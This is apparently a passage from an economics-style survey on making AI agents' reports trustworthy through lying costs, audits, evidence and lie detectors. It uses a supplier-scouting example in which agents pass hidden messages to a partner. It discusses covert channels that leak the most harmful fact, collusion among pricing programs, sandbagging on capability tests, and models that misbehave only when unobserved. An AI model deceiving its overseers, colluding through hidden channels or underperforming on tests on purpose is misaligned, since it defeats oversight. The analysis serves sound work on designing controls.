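Penalties can work well when the offense is visible. Idowu and colleagues describe simulations by Chica and others in which pricing programs learned to keep prices high together. A large enough penalty on prices above the market average nearly eliminated this collusion. Anyone can observe a price, so nobody had to find a message or prove an agreement between the programs.

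Another approach copies the leniency programs of competition law, which spare the first cartel member to confess. This could work well in the supplier example, where the partner learns the truth from an honest report just as it does from a hidden message. It loses nothing if the secret channel closes, so even a small reward could persuade it to disclose the channel. But an accusation without evidence is itself cheap talk, and a partner rewarded for every accusation has a motive to invent some. The partner would have to show how the code works and let others check it on further reports. Leniency is also less promising when the partner profits from keeping the client misinformed.

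### Why one bit can be enough

The remaining condition, capacity, is easily met. The scouting agent only has to convey whether the supplier is good or bad, which takes one bit, the answer to a yes-or-no question. Conveying an exact delay between 0 and 100 days takes fewer than seven bits.

Schroeder de Witt argues that limiting the number of hidden bits may therefore do little to limit the damage. He starts from a problem that the computer scientist Butler Lampson posed in 1973. A customer gives confidential data to a service program, which sends a bill to the program's owner. The owner must not learn the data, but the program could encode some of it in the amount of the bill. Lampson suggested closing such channels where possible and otherwise reducing their capacity. The customer then knows that the owner can learn at most the number of bits each bill can hide, times the number of bills.

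This limits how much leaks, but not which facts leak. Unlike an ordinary program, which doesn't select facts by importance, a strategic agent can leak the most consequential one, such as whether the customer is about to default on a loan. If the owner also recognizes that this is the question worth answering, the two need no messages to agree on it, so the channel has to carry only the answer.

Suppose that a record contains 1,000 yes-or-no facts, that exposing all of them would do the customer 1,000 units of harm, and that one bit leaks. If every fact is equally harmful, the leak does 1 unit of harm, however the fact is chosen. If a single fact accounts for 900 of the 1,000 units, a program that leaks a fact at random still does 1 unit of harm on average, but a strategic agent does 900 under the same one-bit limit.

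According to Schroeder de Witt, a limit on capacity supports a conclusion about harm only if at least one of the following also holds:

- The sender is not strategic.
- The sender and receiver lack the shared knowledge that would make a harmful fact stand out to both.
- The remaining capacity is smaller than the uncertainty about the most harmful fact, measured in bits.

Designers can't count on the first of these with capable language models. The second is a matter of degree. Aharon and colleagues' results suggest that agents from the same family often agree on what stands out, while agents from different families may not. A bit is of little use to a receiver that misunderstands which question it answers. Schroeder de Witt's argument concerns the worst case, and he doesn't estimate how often real agents would reach it.

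The third can hold when harm is spread over many bits. A thief who wants a full engineering design gains little from one bit of it, and Schroeder de Witt accepts that ordinary limits on capacity work in such cases. But the limit has to cover all messages together, because one bit per bill exposes half of a 1,000-bit record after 500 bills. A single bit can also still do harm when the information is spread over many fields, if the receiver needs only a conclusion drawn from them. A lender's decision may depend on hundreds of entries in a customer's file, but the answer to "will this person default?" fits into one bit.

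Rare facts are especially hard to protect this way. If 1% of customers have a certain diagnosis, the uncertainty about whether each customer has it is only about 0.08 bits, so a channel that carries 0.1 bits per customer can convey the diagnosis.

Even a capacity below that uncertainty may not be low enough to protect an open message. In the supplier example, the state contains one bit of information, and a hidden message that arrives with probability $r$ conveys $r$ bits on average. Any $r$ below 1 satisfies Schroeder de Witt's third condition, but the open report becomes useless to the client once $r$ exceeds one half. The capacity doesn't have to be zero to keep the open report honest, because a limit can make the hidden message too unreliable to justify the risk of lying.

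## Making false statements costly

Penalties for hidden messages deter an agent only if somebody might discover the messages. A firm can instead penalize false statements in the open report, which everyone can read and later compare with the facts. The conditions under which any costly message is believable determine how large this penalty must be and when it fails.

### Why the cost must depend on the truth

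*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) gives the standard example. Employers can't tell how productive applicants are before hiring them. Workers in one group produce 1 and workers in the other produce 2. Education at level $y$ costs the less productive workers $y$ and the more productive ones $y/2$, counting time and effort as well as money, but it doesn't change what anyone produces.

Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least $y^*$ of education and 1 to everyone else. Workers then choose either $y^*$ or nothing, since any other amount adds cost without raising pay. The less productive choose nothing if $1 > 2 - y^*$, and the more productive choose $y^*$ if $2 - y^*/2 > 1$. Both conditions hold when

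$$1 < y^* < 2.$$

If education cost $y$ for everyone, it wouldn't distinguish the more productive workers from the less productive. Every worker gains 1 from the higher wage, so both groups would acquire $y^*$ if it was below 1, and neither would if it was above 1.

Even a signal that works can be wasteful. At $y^* = 1.5$, the more productive workers keep 2 − 0.75 = 1.25. If the two groups are equally large, employers who could not tell them apart would pay everyone 1.5, so signaling leaves both groups worse off.

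### Burned money

A sender *burns money* when it gives up something of value and the loss is the same whatever the truth is. For example, an agent could forfeit part of its score when it sends a report. Burning money can still help the receiver tell states apart if the sender gains more from being believed in some states than in others.

Austen-Smith and Banks showed in 2000 that burning can make full revelation possible in Crawford and Sobel's model. Kartik found an error in their main theorem, but proved that full revelation remains possible if the sender can burn enough. In the delay example, an agent with a 12-day bias reveals every delay by burning $2b\theta = 0.24\,\theta$. If it exaggerated the delay slightly, the extra amount it had to burn would exactly equal the value of the extra slack, and a larger exaggeration would give it more slack than it wants.

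This honesty leaves the agent worse off than babbling would. The agent burns 0.12 on average and loses another 0.014 because it gets less slack than it wants. Its total loss is 0.134, compared with 0.098 under babbling and 0.050 in the two-interval equilibrium of cheap talk.

In the supplier example with a hidden channel, burned money doesn't help. The scouting agent gains 1 when the client orders instead of refusing, whether the supplier is good or bad. If every favorable report carries a fee below 1, the agent pays it for all suppliers, and if the fee is above 1, the agent pays it for none.

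### What a false report must cost

A lying cost is different because it applies only when the statement is false. With the hidden channel open, a scouting agent that finds a bad supplier gets 1 for reporting honestly and 2 for writing "good" and secretly telling its partner the truth. If a false open statement costs the agent $k$, the lie brings $2 - k$. Honesty is therefore at least as good when

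$$2 - k \le 1, \quad\text{or}\quad k \ge 1.$$

If the supplier is good, the report "good" is true and carries no lying cost. The client can believe the report again, and its average payoff returns from 1 to 1.5. The agent's average payoff is 2, the same as when it had no hidden channel. The agents may still be exchanging hidden messages, but nobody has had to detect or decode them. The agent never incurs the lying cost in this equilibrium, whereas Spence's workers have to pay for their education.

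If $k$ is above 1, telling the truth is the agent's best choice whatever the client does, as long as the partner learns the truth either way. This removes the babbling equilibrium.

A smaller cost gives the client none of the benefit. For any $k$ between 0 and 1, the agent writes "good" about all good suppliers and half of the bad ones, the client acts on a fraction $k$ of the favorable reports, and the client still earns only 1.

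The cost of lying must be at least what the agent gains by misleading the client. If an agent loses 3 instead of 1 when the client refuses a bad supplier, the lying cost must be at least 3. The required cost doesn't depend on the partner's stakes, so a designer doesn't have to know how much the agents gain by coordinating. It is lower when the hidden channel is unreliable. If the hidden message arrives with probability $r$, honesty requires a lying cost $k \ge 2r - 1$, so a cost of 0.5 is enough at $r = 0.75$.

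An overseer cannot punish a hidden message it cannot detect, but it can punish a false report that a supplier is good, because the report leads to an order and the delivery reveals the supplier's quality. Audits can also deter false reports without catching all of them, since a penalty of 10 for one false report in ten has the same expected value as a penalty of 1 for every false report.

Honest mistakes limit how severe the penalty can be. Suppose the agent's findings are wrong 10% of the time, and it pays $G$ whenever a supplier it called good turns out bad. Writing "good" then costs it $0.1G$ on average after a favorable finding and $0.9G$ after an unfavorable one. The client's order is worth 1 to the agent in both cases, so the agent reports its findings truthfully only if $G$ is between about 1.1 and 10. Above 10, the agent calls every supplier bad and the client learns nothing. As in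 Spence's example, the expected cost of the statement must be below its benefit when it is probably true and above its benefit when it is probably false.

### Exaggeration that readers can correct

When reports concern matters of degree, a small lie may be much less costly than a large one. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) adds such a cost to Crawford and Sobel's model. In the version with uniform states, an agent that claims a delay of $m$ when the true delay is $\theta$ incurs a cost of $k(m-\theta)^2$, where $k$ sets the cost's strength. This cost might represent the risk of an audit, the work of fabricating consistent evidence, or a dislike of lying.

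Agents still exaggerate, because the first small step away from the truth costs almost nothing and brings extra slack. Let $\rho(\theta)$ be the delay that an agent claims when the true delay is $\theta$. If the manager can work out $\theta$ from the claim, the agent must not gain by claiming slightly more, which requires

$$\rho'(\theta) = \frac{b}{k\,(\rho(\theta)-\theta)}.$$

With a bias of 12 days and $k = 1$, the agent writes about "42" for a 30-day delay, and the manager correctly reads this as 30. Under cheap talk, if the manager subtracted 12 days, the agent would add another 12. Here the escalation stops because each further exaggeration brings a larger penalty. But if the agent honestly wrote "30", the manager would take it to mean about 19 days, so the agent keeps exaggerating.

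Full revelation fails at the top of the scale. If no report may exceed 100 days, an agent with a long delay has no larger number left to report. With $k = 1$, the agent reveals every delay up to 83 days and claims "100" for all longer ones. At 83 days it is indifferent, because either choice gives it a loss of 0.029. If it reveals the delay, half of that loss comes from getting too little slack and half from exaggerating. If it claims "100", almost all of the loss comes from the larger lie.

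Kartik's formulas give the following results for a 12-day bias. The agent's loss includes its lying costs.

| Strength of lying cost $k$ | Delays revealed exactly | Largest exaggeration among them | Manager's typical error | Agent's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (best cheap talk) | None | Not defined | 19 days | 0.050 |
| 0.25 | Up to 56 days | 42 days | 8 days | 0.044 |
| 1 | Up to 83 days | 12 days | 2 days | 0.027 |
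| 4 | Up to 95 days | 3 days | 0.3 days | 0.018 |

The agent benefits from stronger lying costs here, even though it bears some of them, because they partly replace the commitment to honesty that it can't make under cheap talk. They also give the manager less reason to let the agent set the slack. Kartik proved that for biases below 3/16 (about 19 days), the manager does better by reading the reports than by delegating the decision when $k$ is at least 1/4.

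The same approach makes the open report informative when the agent wants 30 days of extra slack and can secretly send the planning agent exact figures. Without lying costs, the manager's typical error is 29 days with the hidden channel and 21 days without it. With $k = 1$ and the hidden channel open, the agent reveals every delay up to 60 days in its open report, and the manager's typical error falls to 7 days. In this model, the open report conveys some information whenever $b < k + 1/4$.

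Readers can correct for exaggeration only if they expect it. Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007), in *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*, studied senders whose reports have no upper limit. Such senders can fully reveal what they know at any positive lying cost. They inflate their claims, and sophisticated readers infer the truth, but readers who take the claims literally are systematically misled. An agent's reports can therefore fully inform a manager who knows how much it exaggerates, yet mislead a new manager who doesn't.

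### A costly report with free remarks

Formal reports often come with informal comments. In *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk* (Kartik, 2004), a sales agent submits a demand forecast that takes work to falsify and can add a remark that takes no effort, such as a hope that this forecast, unlike the usual ones, isn't too high.

When falsifying the report costs very little, every sender submits the highest possible report and the free remark carries all the information. With the 12-day bias, this is an equilibrium when $k$ is at most about 0.014. The agent writes "100 days" in the formal field for every delay and uses the remark to tell the manager whether the delay is under or over 26 days. Someone who read only the formal field would wrongly conclude that the agent conveys nothing.

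Even a tiny lying cost rules out babbling here, provided the manager takes an unexpectedly low figure to mean the shortest delay. An agent facing no delay would then truthfully report "0", since it prefers no slack to the 50 days it gets under babbling. Kartik showed that whenever an informative cheap-talk equilibrium exists, equilibria with lying costs do not approach babbling as those costs shrink to zero.

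### Why a tiny cost differs from no cost

As the lying cost approaches zero, a report with an upper limit becomes as uninformative as cheap talk. *Private Languages* (Bertomeu, 2026) shows that a report without an upper limit can instead approach full revelation, in a model where the standard for a truthful report is imperfect and only the sender can see it.

Suppose the agent knows that a supplier will be 30 days late, but the firm's approved forecasting tool shows 36. An auditor compares the agent's report with the tool's output, so the agent faces a penalty for departing from 36. If the penalty is large, the agent passes on the tool's errors. With a small penalty, the agent exaggerates so much that its claims for different delays lie far apart, and the tool's errors are too small relative to those gaps to confuse the manager. In a version with normally distributed states and errors, Bertomeu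 found that a stronger penalty always leaves the reader more uncertain.

If the cost is exactly zero, no number costs more to report than another, and communication reverts to cheap talk. Bertomeu's result also needs assumptions beyond a positive cost. Senders in higher states must gain more from a higher action, and the reader's response must approach the full-information response as the cost falls. The tool's output doesn't have to depend on the delay. Agents with different delays can gain different amounts from exaggerating, and the manager can learn from how far each agent's report departs from the tool's output.

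The required exaggeration is enormous. With a 12-day bias, $k = 0.0001$ and no errors in the tool, the agent would claim about 4,900 days for a 100-day delay. Its total penalty doesn't vanish as the penalty for a given lie shrinks, because it tells larger lies. By Bertomeu's formula, the average penalty approaches 0.12, exactly what the agent would lose by burning money. A real agent might refuse to report on such terms, and the reporting form would probably reject the number.

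Bertomeu found that combining free labels with costly numbers works better than using either alone when the sender's and reader's interests conflict moderately. When their interests nearly agree, both are better off with free labels alone.

### Penalizing untruth or deception

*Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2020) distinguishes lying, which depends on the accepted meaning of the words, from deception, which depends on how the audience interprets them. A false statement does not mislead readers who correct for it, but a true one can mislead readers who expect exaggeration.

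In *Truth and Deception*, Bertomeu and Cheynel (2026) assign separate costs to lying and deception. The sender wants the reader's estimate of the state to be high. It incurs a lying cost of strength $c$ for departing from what counts as truthful in an imperfect language, and a deception cost of strength $e$ when the reader's estimate differs from the sender's. Bertomeu and Cheynel study equilibria in which reports and estimates follow linear rules.

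Raising the lying cost reduces exaggeration but makes the sender pass on more of the language's errors, so the reader learns less. Raising the deception cost makes the sender filter out those errors, but it also increases exaggeration, because readers respond more strongly to a more informative report and the sender has more to gain from each step of exaggeration. With only a lying cost, all the errors reach the reader, and raising it reduces exaggeration without adding information.

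Suppose the sender knows the state exactly, the state and the language's error each have a variance of 1, and $e = 1$. Bertomeu and Cheynel's equations then give these results:

| Lying cost $c$ | Average exaggeration | Variance that remains for the reader | Sender's average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 48% | 0.26 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 28% | 0.38 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 1% | 4.2 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 0.01% | 49 |

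As $c$ approaches zero, the reader learns everything, but both exaggeration and the sender's cost grow without limit. When $c$ is zero, the only straight-line equilibrium is babbling. Interval equilibria like those of Crawford and Sobel may still exist, but they can't reveal everything.

Bertomeu and Cheynel therefore recommend combining a very high deception cost with a moderate lying cost. In the example, this combination approaches full revelation at an average cost to the sender of 1. An extra penalty for statements that are untrue and deceptive can bring the sender's cost close to zero, although the model sometimes makes this penalty negative. They treat the result as a reason to be lenient toward lies that mislead nobody, not as a literal schedule of fines.

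In the supplier example, the firm could charge the scouting agent 1 whenever the client mistakes a bad supplier for a good one. This deception cost supports honest reports just as well as a lying cost of 1, but it doesn't remove babbling. If the client ignores all reports, its belief is the same whatever the agent writes, and so is the agent's deception cost. A lying cost depends on what the agent writes, so it can get the client to read reports again after communication has collapsed.

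### True statements that mislead

An agent can avoid a lying cost by saying something true but misleading. A scouting agent that finds a bad supplier might write, "This supplier passed every inspection on file", when the file contains one old inspection. The sentence is true, so the lying cost doesn't apply. If the client takes it to mean "good", the agent gets 2 again, and raising the lying cost won't change that.

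Kartik extends the model of lying costs to vague statements and silence. One natural rule judges a vague statement by the reading closest to the truth, so an agent facing a 30-day delay can write "between 20 and 60 days" with no lying cost. Because this agent always wants the manager to believe in a longer delay, the manager can protect against this by treating every range as its lowest value, here 20 days. The agent then can't gain from being vague, since an exact "30" would also have no lying cost and would get it at least as much slack.

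The client can respond to the scouting agent in the same way, by treating anything other than a plain "good" as "bad". An agent with a good supplier loses nothing under this rule, since it can truthfully write "good". If the lying cost is at least 1, an agent with a bad supplier can't gain by writing "good", and the client's rule ensures that evasion earns it no more than an honest "bad".

The rule works only if "good" has a definite meaning that someone can check, such as delivery by March 1 with no more than 1% defective parts. The client must also know which conclusion the agent wants it to draw. Skepticism has to be common too, because if even a few clients read the inspection sentence as praise, an agent with a bad supplier will always prefer it to saying "bad", since it may fool someone and carries no penalty. Kartik also notes an equilibrium in which every sender withholds information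 and the reader learns nothing, though standard restrictions on the reader's beliefs rule it out.

A deception cost closes the loophole directly, because it applies to the client's mistake and not to the agent's words. It is harder to administer, however, because, as Bertomeu and Cheynel point out, a lying penalty requires only comparing the message with a shared language, while a deception penalty requires assessing how the reader made its decision. Sharing the client's losses with the agent would have a similar effect without requiring anyone to determine what the client believed.

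### When AI makes signals cheap

Trusting reports that look hard to produce is a possible alternative to penalties, but AI assistance weakens it by reducing the cost differences that Spence's condition requires. Vaccari (2026), in *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling*, studies applicants of high or low ability who submit written work and may privately buy AI help. Weaker applicants save more effort by using AI, so they start using it at a lower quality of work. Over some range of quality, they can improve their work at lower cost than stronger applicants who still write without AI.

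One of Vaccari's examples shows how this can make a signal useless. Four fifths of applicants are strong, and being judged strong instead of weak is worth 1. Producing each unit of quality by hand costs a weak applicant 10 and a strong one 8. An AI subscription costs about 0.35 and lets an applicant produce up to half a unit of quality at almost no further cost. Weak applicants subscribe once they aim for a quality of 0.035, where both methods cost them the same.

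Beyond that point, a strong applicant would regain its cost advantage only at a quality of about 0.53, fifteen times as high, which would cost it another 0.33. Standing out would raise its assessment by only 0.2, from the average of 0.8 to 1. So everyone submits work of the same quality, and the employer learns nothing from it.

In general, let $\pi$ be the share of strong applicants, $\Delta$ the value of being judged strong instead of weak, $v$ the cost to a weak applicant of sending the common signal, and $E$ the extra amount a strong applicant must spend to get past the range where its advantage shrinks. When prices create such a range, an equilibrium in which everyone sends the same signal exists exactly when

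$$v \le \pi\Delta \quad\text{and}\quad E \ge (1-\pi)\Delta.$$

Weak and strong applicants send the same signal only if weak applicants gain from sending it and strong applicants would lose more than they gain by sending a different one. Vaccari assumes that employers attribute an unexpected signal to the type of applicant with more to gain from sending it.

Evidence that AI can't easily produce, such as a supervised work trial, can make signals distinguish strong applicants from weak ones again. At the example's fixed prices, all applicants send the same signals if the trial's length, measured by its cost to a weak applicant, is at most 0.45. Between 0.45 and 0.65, some weak applicants drop out, and the common signal becomes partly informative. From 0.65 on, the signals separate the two groups completely. But a provider that can change its prices may respond to a longer trial by selling to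 different customers, and Vaccari finds that this can reduce the information employers get.

AI assistance doesn't always make signals uninformative. If several providers sell the same technology, competition eliminates subscription fees and lowers usage prices to the cost of computing, and signals then fully reveal ability. But because AI also makes strong applicants easier to imitate, they may have to produce so much more that the extra work outweighs what AI saves them.

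An AI agent scouting suppliers may be able to write a long, polished report on a bad supplier as easily as on a good one. If so, the report's length and polish are not evidence of the supplier's quality. But a supplier's promise to pay a large penalty for late delivery remains informative even if an AI drafts it.

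## Checking claims with evidence, audits and track records

A penalty for false reports works only if somebody finds out which reports were false. In the supplier example, the delivery shows whether the report was true, but only after the order has been placed, and many claims are never tested so clearly. A client can also ask for evidence with the report, check a sample of reports, or look at how an agent's earlier claims turned out, all without having to find a hidden message.

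### Why withholding evidence reveals bad news

Suppose the scouting agent can attach a supplier's inspection certificate to its open report or leave it out, but can't forge one. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in separate 1981 papers that a sender in this position may reveal everything it knows, even though nobody forces it to.

For example, suppose a supplier's quality is 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability. The client orders a quantity equal to the quality it expects, and the agent always wants a larger order.

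1. If no agent shows a certificate, the client expects a quality of 2 and orders 2. An agent with a quality-3 supplier can get an order of 3 by showing the certificate, so it does.
2. A missing certificate now means quality 1 or 2, so the client orders 1.5. An agent with a quality-2 supplier can get 2 by showing the certificate, so it does too.
3. Only agents with quality-1 suppliers still show nothing. The client works this out and orders 1.

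Economists call this process *unraveling*. It doesn't depend on the partner agent, because a hidden message can't produce a certificate for a supplier that doesn't have one. In the earlier example, the client refuses without more information, so the agent shows a certificate for every good supplier. The client's average payoff is 1.5 again, even with the hidden channel open.

Unraveling works best when the client can respond to small differences in quality. Titova and Zhang (2025) point out in *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* that it can fail when the recipient has only a few possible actions. Suppose the client can only order or refuse. Compared with refusing, it gains 3 by ordering from a quality-3 supplier, loses 1 with quality 2 and loses 4 with quality 1. If the agent proves only that the quality is "at least 2", the client gains 1 on average by ordering, so it orders. An agent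 with a quality-3 supplier has no reason to prove more, because this proof already gets it the order. The client therefore buys from quality-2 suppliers that it would have refused had it known their quality. Its average gain across all three qualities is ⅔, instead of the 1 it would get if it always knew the quality.

### Missing evidence, costs and trusting readers

A missing certificate is weaker evidence of low quality if some agents have an innocent reason for not showing one. Suppose that half of the suppliers at each quality level have never been inspected. Suppliers with certificates for quality 2 or 3 still show them, but the silent group now includes uninspected suppliers of every quality, and its average quality is 1.75. A supplier with a certificate for quality 1 hides it and gets an order of 1.75, the same as an uninspected supplier of quality 3.

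The unraveling can stop partway if showing a certificate reduces the agent's payoff. If the reduction is 0.6, an agent with a quality-3 supplier still shows its certificate, because 3 − 0.6 = 2.4 is more than the 2 it would get by staying silent. The client then orders 1.5 when it sees no certificate. An agent with a quality-2 supplier stays silent, because it would get only 2 − 0.6 = 1.4 by showing a certificate.

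*Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) reviews further reasons why firms disclose less than the theory predicts. Some avoid collecting data that customers might later demand. Others hold back good news because disclosing it today would make silence harder to explain when the news is bad. A scouting agent could likewise avoid collecting data by never requesting an inspection that might go badly. A client can prevent this by requiring the same inspection for every supplier.

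Jin and colleagues then removed all these obstacles in the laboratory and found that unraveling still failed. Senders could either prove a number to a receiver at no cost or say nothing, and they earned more when the receiver guessed higher. Participants played 45 rounds with changing partners and took both roles. Most receivers who got no report guessed higher than the equilibrium predicts, and many guessed far above the average number that senders had withheld. Senders took advantage by withholding more.

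Telling receivers the true number after each round corrected the mistake. Telling them the average of the disclosed numbers had no effect, but showing them how often senders disclosed each number improved their guesses and led senders to disclose more. In the journal version, *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), senders' beliefs about receivers were accurate on average, so the receivers were mostly responsible for the failure. A firm that relies on certificates should therefore show its managers how suppliers without certificates performed.

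### Certificates before two readers

According to *Lobbying with two audiences*, when two readers see the same report, certificates rule out mutual discipline but make *mutual subversion* possible. In mutual subversion, the sender would reveal everything to each reader alone but not to both together.

A lone reader can usually learn the truth by assuming the worst when the agent shows no certificate. With two states, this fails only if the agent wants the reader to choose wrongly in both. If the agent wants this of both readers, it also wants them to be wrong when it reports publicly, so a public report cannot reveal the state either. Therefore, if a public certified report reveals the state, at least one reader could also have learned it in private.

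As an example of mutual subversion, suppose the agent wants a production planner to treat every supplier as good, and a price negotiator to treat every supplier as bad and bargain harder. The agent gains 1 when the planner correctly identifies a good supplier and loses 2 when the planner correctly identifies a bad one. With the negotiator, it gains 1 for a bad supplier correctly identified and loses 2 for a good one. If each deals with the agent alone, the planner can demand proof of good quality and treat silence as "bad", while the negotiator can demand proof of bad quality and treat silence as "good", so both learn the truth.

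In public, both readers see the same silence. If they take silence to mean "bad", an agent with a good supplier gets 1 − 2 = −1 by proving it and 0 by staying silent. If they take silence to mean "good", an agent with a bad supplier has the same reason to stay silent. The example assumes that readers who see the same report hold the same belief, and that each must be at least two-thirds sure before acting on the conclusion the agent dislikes.

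Separate certified messages would inform both readers here. But the agent wouldn't choose them, because under mutual subversion the sender is always better off communicating in public.

### Abilities that agents can hide but not fake

AI agents may sometimes gain by looking less able than they are, for instance when a high test score leads their operator to restrict them. Deliberately underperforming on a test is known as *sandbagging*. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) studies such agents under *partial verification*, where an agent can prove some claims about itself but not others. In the model, a more able agent can pass every test that a less able one can, and it can also fail on purpose. A high score proves ability because no agent can pass a test beyond its ability, but a low score may come from an able agent that chose to fail.

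Their main example resembles the model of delays, except that the agent sets the slack itself instead of only reporting, and the firm limits how many days it may add. Delays are spread evenly between 0 and 100 days, and the agent wants $b$ days more slack than the firm does. If the firm knows $b$, the best limit is $100 - b$. A limit of $L$ days changes the agent's choice only when the delay is above $L - b$, because otherwise the agent wants no more than $L$ days. For delays above $L - b$, the best single amount of slack is the midpoint between $L - b$ and 100, which equals $L$ when $L = 100 - b$.

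Now suppose the firm faces two equally likely kinds of agent. The less able kind can schedule at most 90 days of slack, and the more able kind can schedule 100. The firm tests the agent before setting the limit.

- *More able agents have less bias.* If the biases are 30 days for the less able agent and 10 for the more able one, the best limits are 70 and 90 days. The more able agent gains nothing by failing the test, and the less able one can't pass it. The firm does as well as if it knew exactly which agent it had.
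- *More able agents have more bias.* If the biases are 10 and 30 days, the best limits are 90 and 70. The more able agent can now fail on purpose and get the looser limit. The test is useless, and the firm does best with a limit of about 78 days for everyone.

Bergemann and colleagues prove both results for a continuous range of abilities. A test works only if an agent never gets more freedom by scoring lower. Their general model also covers agents that understate their ability and then break the rules set for weaker agents, so a firm must prevent both at once.

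This analysis applies even if the agent doesn't understand the test. Bergemann and colleagues note that if developers retrain or remove only the models whose misconduct they detect, models that misbehave only when unobserved are more likely to survive. But hidden channels could undermine the assumption that agents can't fake ability. A weak agent that secretly receives answers from a stronger partner can pass a test beyond its own ability, so a tester has to cut the agent off from its partners.

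### Random audits

Instead of waiting for evidence, the client can collect it. Suppose it checks a fraction $a$ of favorable reports against the facts, and the agent pays a penalty $F$ for each false report that a check exposes. With the hidden channel open, the agent gains 1 by lying about a bad supplier, so the expected penalty deters it when

$$aF \ge 1.$$

The penalty has to be at least 20 if the client audits 5% of favorable reports, but only 4 if it audits 25%. If the audit comes before the order, a liar who fails it also loses the order, so the penalty needed at 5% falls to 19.

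The client only needs to audit favorable reports, since the agent never gains by calling a good supplier bad. Half of all honest reports are favorable, so at the lowest audit rate that keeps the agent honest, $a = 1/F$, the client pays for an average of $1/(2F)$ audits per report. Believing the reports is worth 0.5 per report to the client, so auditing is worthwhile whenever one audit costs less than $F$.

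Penalties for hidden messages must meet a condition of the same form. But the client chooses $a$, while the probability of discovering a hidden message depends on how well the agents conceal it. Better concealment doesn't weaken an audit, because the audit checks the report against the supplier. An audit also catches agents that lie without using a hidden channel, but it doesn't stop agents from exchanging hidden messages, which could still do harm in other ways.

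Audits deter lies only if the client carries them out. When every report is honest, audits find nothing, so the client is tempted to skip them and save the expense. Suppose an audit costs 0.2 and the client decides after each favorable report whether to buy one. In equilibrium, the agent lies about one bad supplier in nine, just often enough to make an audit worth its cost. The client's average payoff is about 1.39, compared with nearly 1.5 if it could commit to auditing 5% of favorable reports, with a penalty of 19 for each lie caught.

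*Cheap Talk and Lie Detection* finds a related pattern when there are many states and the sender always wants a higher action. In the receiver's best equilibrium, senders in the highest states make precise, true claims, and senders in the lowest states imitate them. The receiver inspects both groups' claims at random. Senders in the middle states make a vague claim that the receiver never inspects.

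### When it is better not to look

Auditing an agent's actions instead of its statements can backfire. *Do Actions Speak Louder than Words?* (Anderlini, Gerardi and Lagunoff, 2014) studies two decision makers who act in sequence. Only the first knows the state, and the second can either observe the first's action or commit in advance to hearing only a message that doesn't directly affect payoffs.

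Suppose the agent sets the slack for one order, and the manager then sets the slack for another order with the same delay. The agent wants 12 extra days on both orders. If the manager will infer the delay from the agent's decision, the agent has another reason to set a high number, and in the model it adds 24 days instead of 12. The manager corrects for this and sets the second order's slack exactly right, but the first order's slack is off by 24 days, a squared error of 576.

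If the manager instead commits to relying on the agent's words, the agent adds only 12 days to the first order, which gives a squared error of 144. The manager knows less about the second order, but the expected squared error on that order can't exceed the variance of the delays. If delays have a standard deviation of 20 days, the total is at most 144 + 400 = 544, so the manager does better without the audit.

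The result depends on what each side wants. If each side wants extra slack only on the order it controls, the agent's wish for more slack now and its wish to hold down the manager's later choice cancel out. Anderlini and colleagues find that auditing is then the better choice and consider this case typical of firms. Cases where one side wants more of everything are more common in politics.

### Lie detectors that make mistakes

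A lie detector, such as a classifier trained to recognize deceptive text, gives only imperfect evidence, whereas an audit establishes the facts. *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence* (Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu, 2018) adds such a detector to a two-state cheap-talk game in which the sender always wants the receiver to choose wrongly. The detector raises an alarm with probability $\beta$ after a lie and with a smaller probability $\alpha$ after a true statement.

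No separating equilibrium exists, since a sender with opposed interests would never reveal the state completely. But the kind of mistakes the detector makes affects how often the sender tells the truth. Pawlick and colleagues call a detector *aggressive* if it catches most lies but raises many false alarms ($\beta > 1 - \alpha$), and *conservative* if it avoids false alarms but misses more lies. Their formulas give the following results when both states are equally likely and both mistakes are equally bad.

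| Detector | Alarms after lies | Alarms after true statements | True statements | Receiver chooses correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 90% | 30% | 87.5% | 75% |
| Conservative | 70% | 10% | 12.5% | 75% |

With the conservative detector, the sender lies most of the time and the receiver learns to take each statement to mean its opposite. The receiver does equally well in both cases, so more true statements don't mean more information. A detector with alarm rates of 80% and 20%, which have the same gap but make the error rates equal, would let the receiver choose correctly 80% of the time.

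The scouting agent shares some of the client's interests, since it wants the client to recognize good suppliers, but a detector without a penalty doesn't make it honest. If it admits that a supplier is bad, the client will certainly refuse, whereas a lie may go undetected. The agent therefore writes "good" about every supplier, and its reports carry no information. With the conservative detector in the table, the client orders unless there is an alarm and earns 1.15 on average, compared with 1 if it ignores both the reports and the detector.

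A detector can do more when the sender's and receiver's interests overlap more. Balbuzanov (2019), in *Lies and consequences*, shows that full revelation is then possible even if the receiver detects fewer than half of all lies. If every message must name a precise state, improving an imperfect detector can destroy this equilibrium. If vague messages are also allowed, full revelation is possible at every sufficiently high detection rate.

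Better detection can also lead to more lying, as in *Bayesian Persuasion with Lie Detection*, where the sender commits in advance to a rule for when to lie. While detection is weak, the extra lying fully offsets any improvement in detection, so neither side's payoff changes. The receiver benefits only once detection is good enough.

### Claims of ability as a market for lemons

The client has to decide which scouting agent to trust before hiring one. Agents find each other through protocols such as the Model Context Protocol (MCP) and Agent2Agent (A2A), which let an agent publish a list of its skills and tell others how to call it. Mittal (2026) observes in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* that these lists have no field for the agent's success rate, the evidence for its claims or their expiry date.

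Mittal compares this with George Akerlof's 1970 analysis of used cars. Buyers who can't tell good cars from bad ones ("lemons") pay only an average price, which drives the owners of good cars out of the market. Suppose that capable agents succeed at 92% of tasks and weak ones at 55%, that half of the agents are capable, and that callers pay in proportion to the success rate they expect. Every agent can advertise the same skill for free, so callers expect 73.5% from all of them. If becoming capable costs anything, no single agent gains by paying for it, because callers can't see the difference, so when agents have the choice, they all end up at 55%.

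An agent may overclaim without being strategic, unlike the agents in most of the models discussed so far. Language models often misjudge their own competence and can give a fluent but false answer without any sign of doubt, a failure Mittal calls *confident-wrong*. Asking several agents may not reveal the error, since agents with similar training tend to make the same mistakes.

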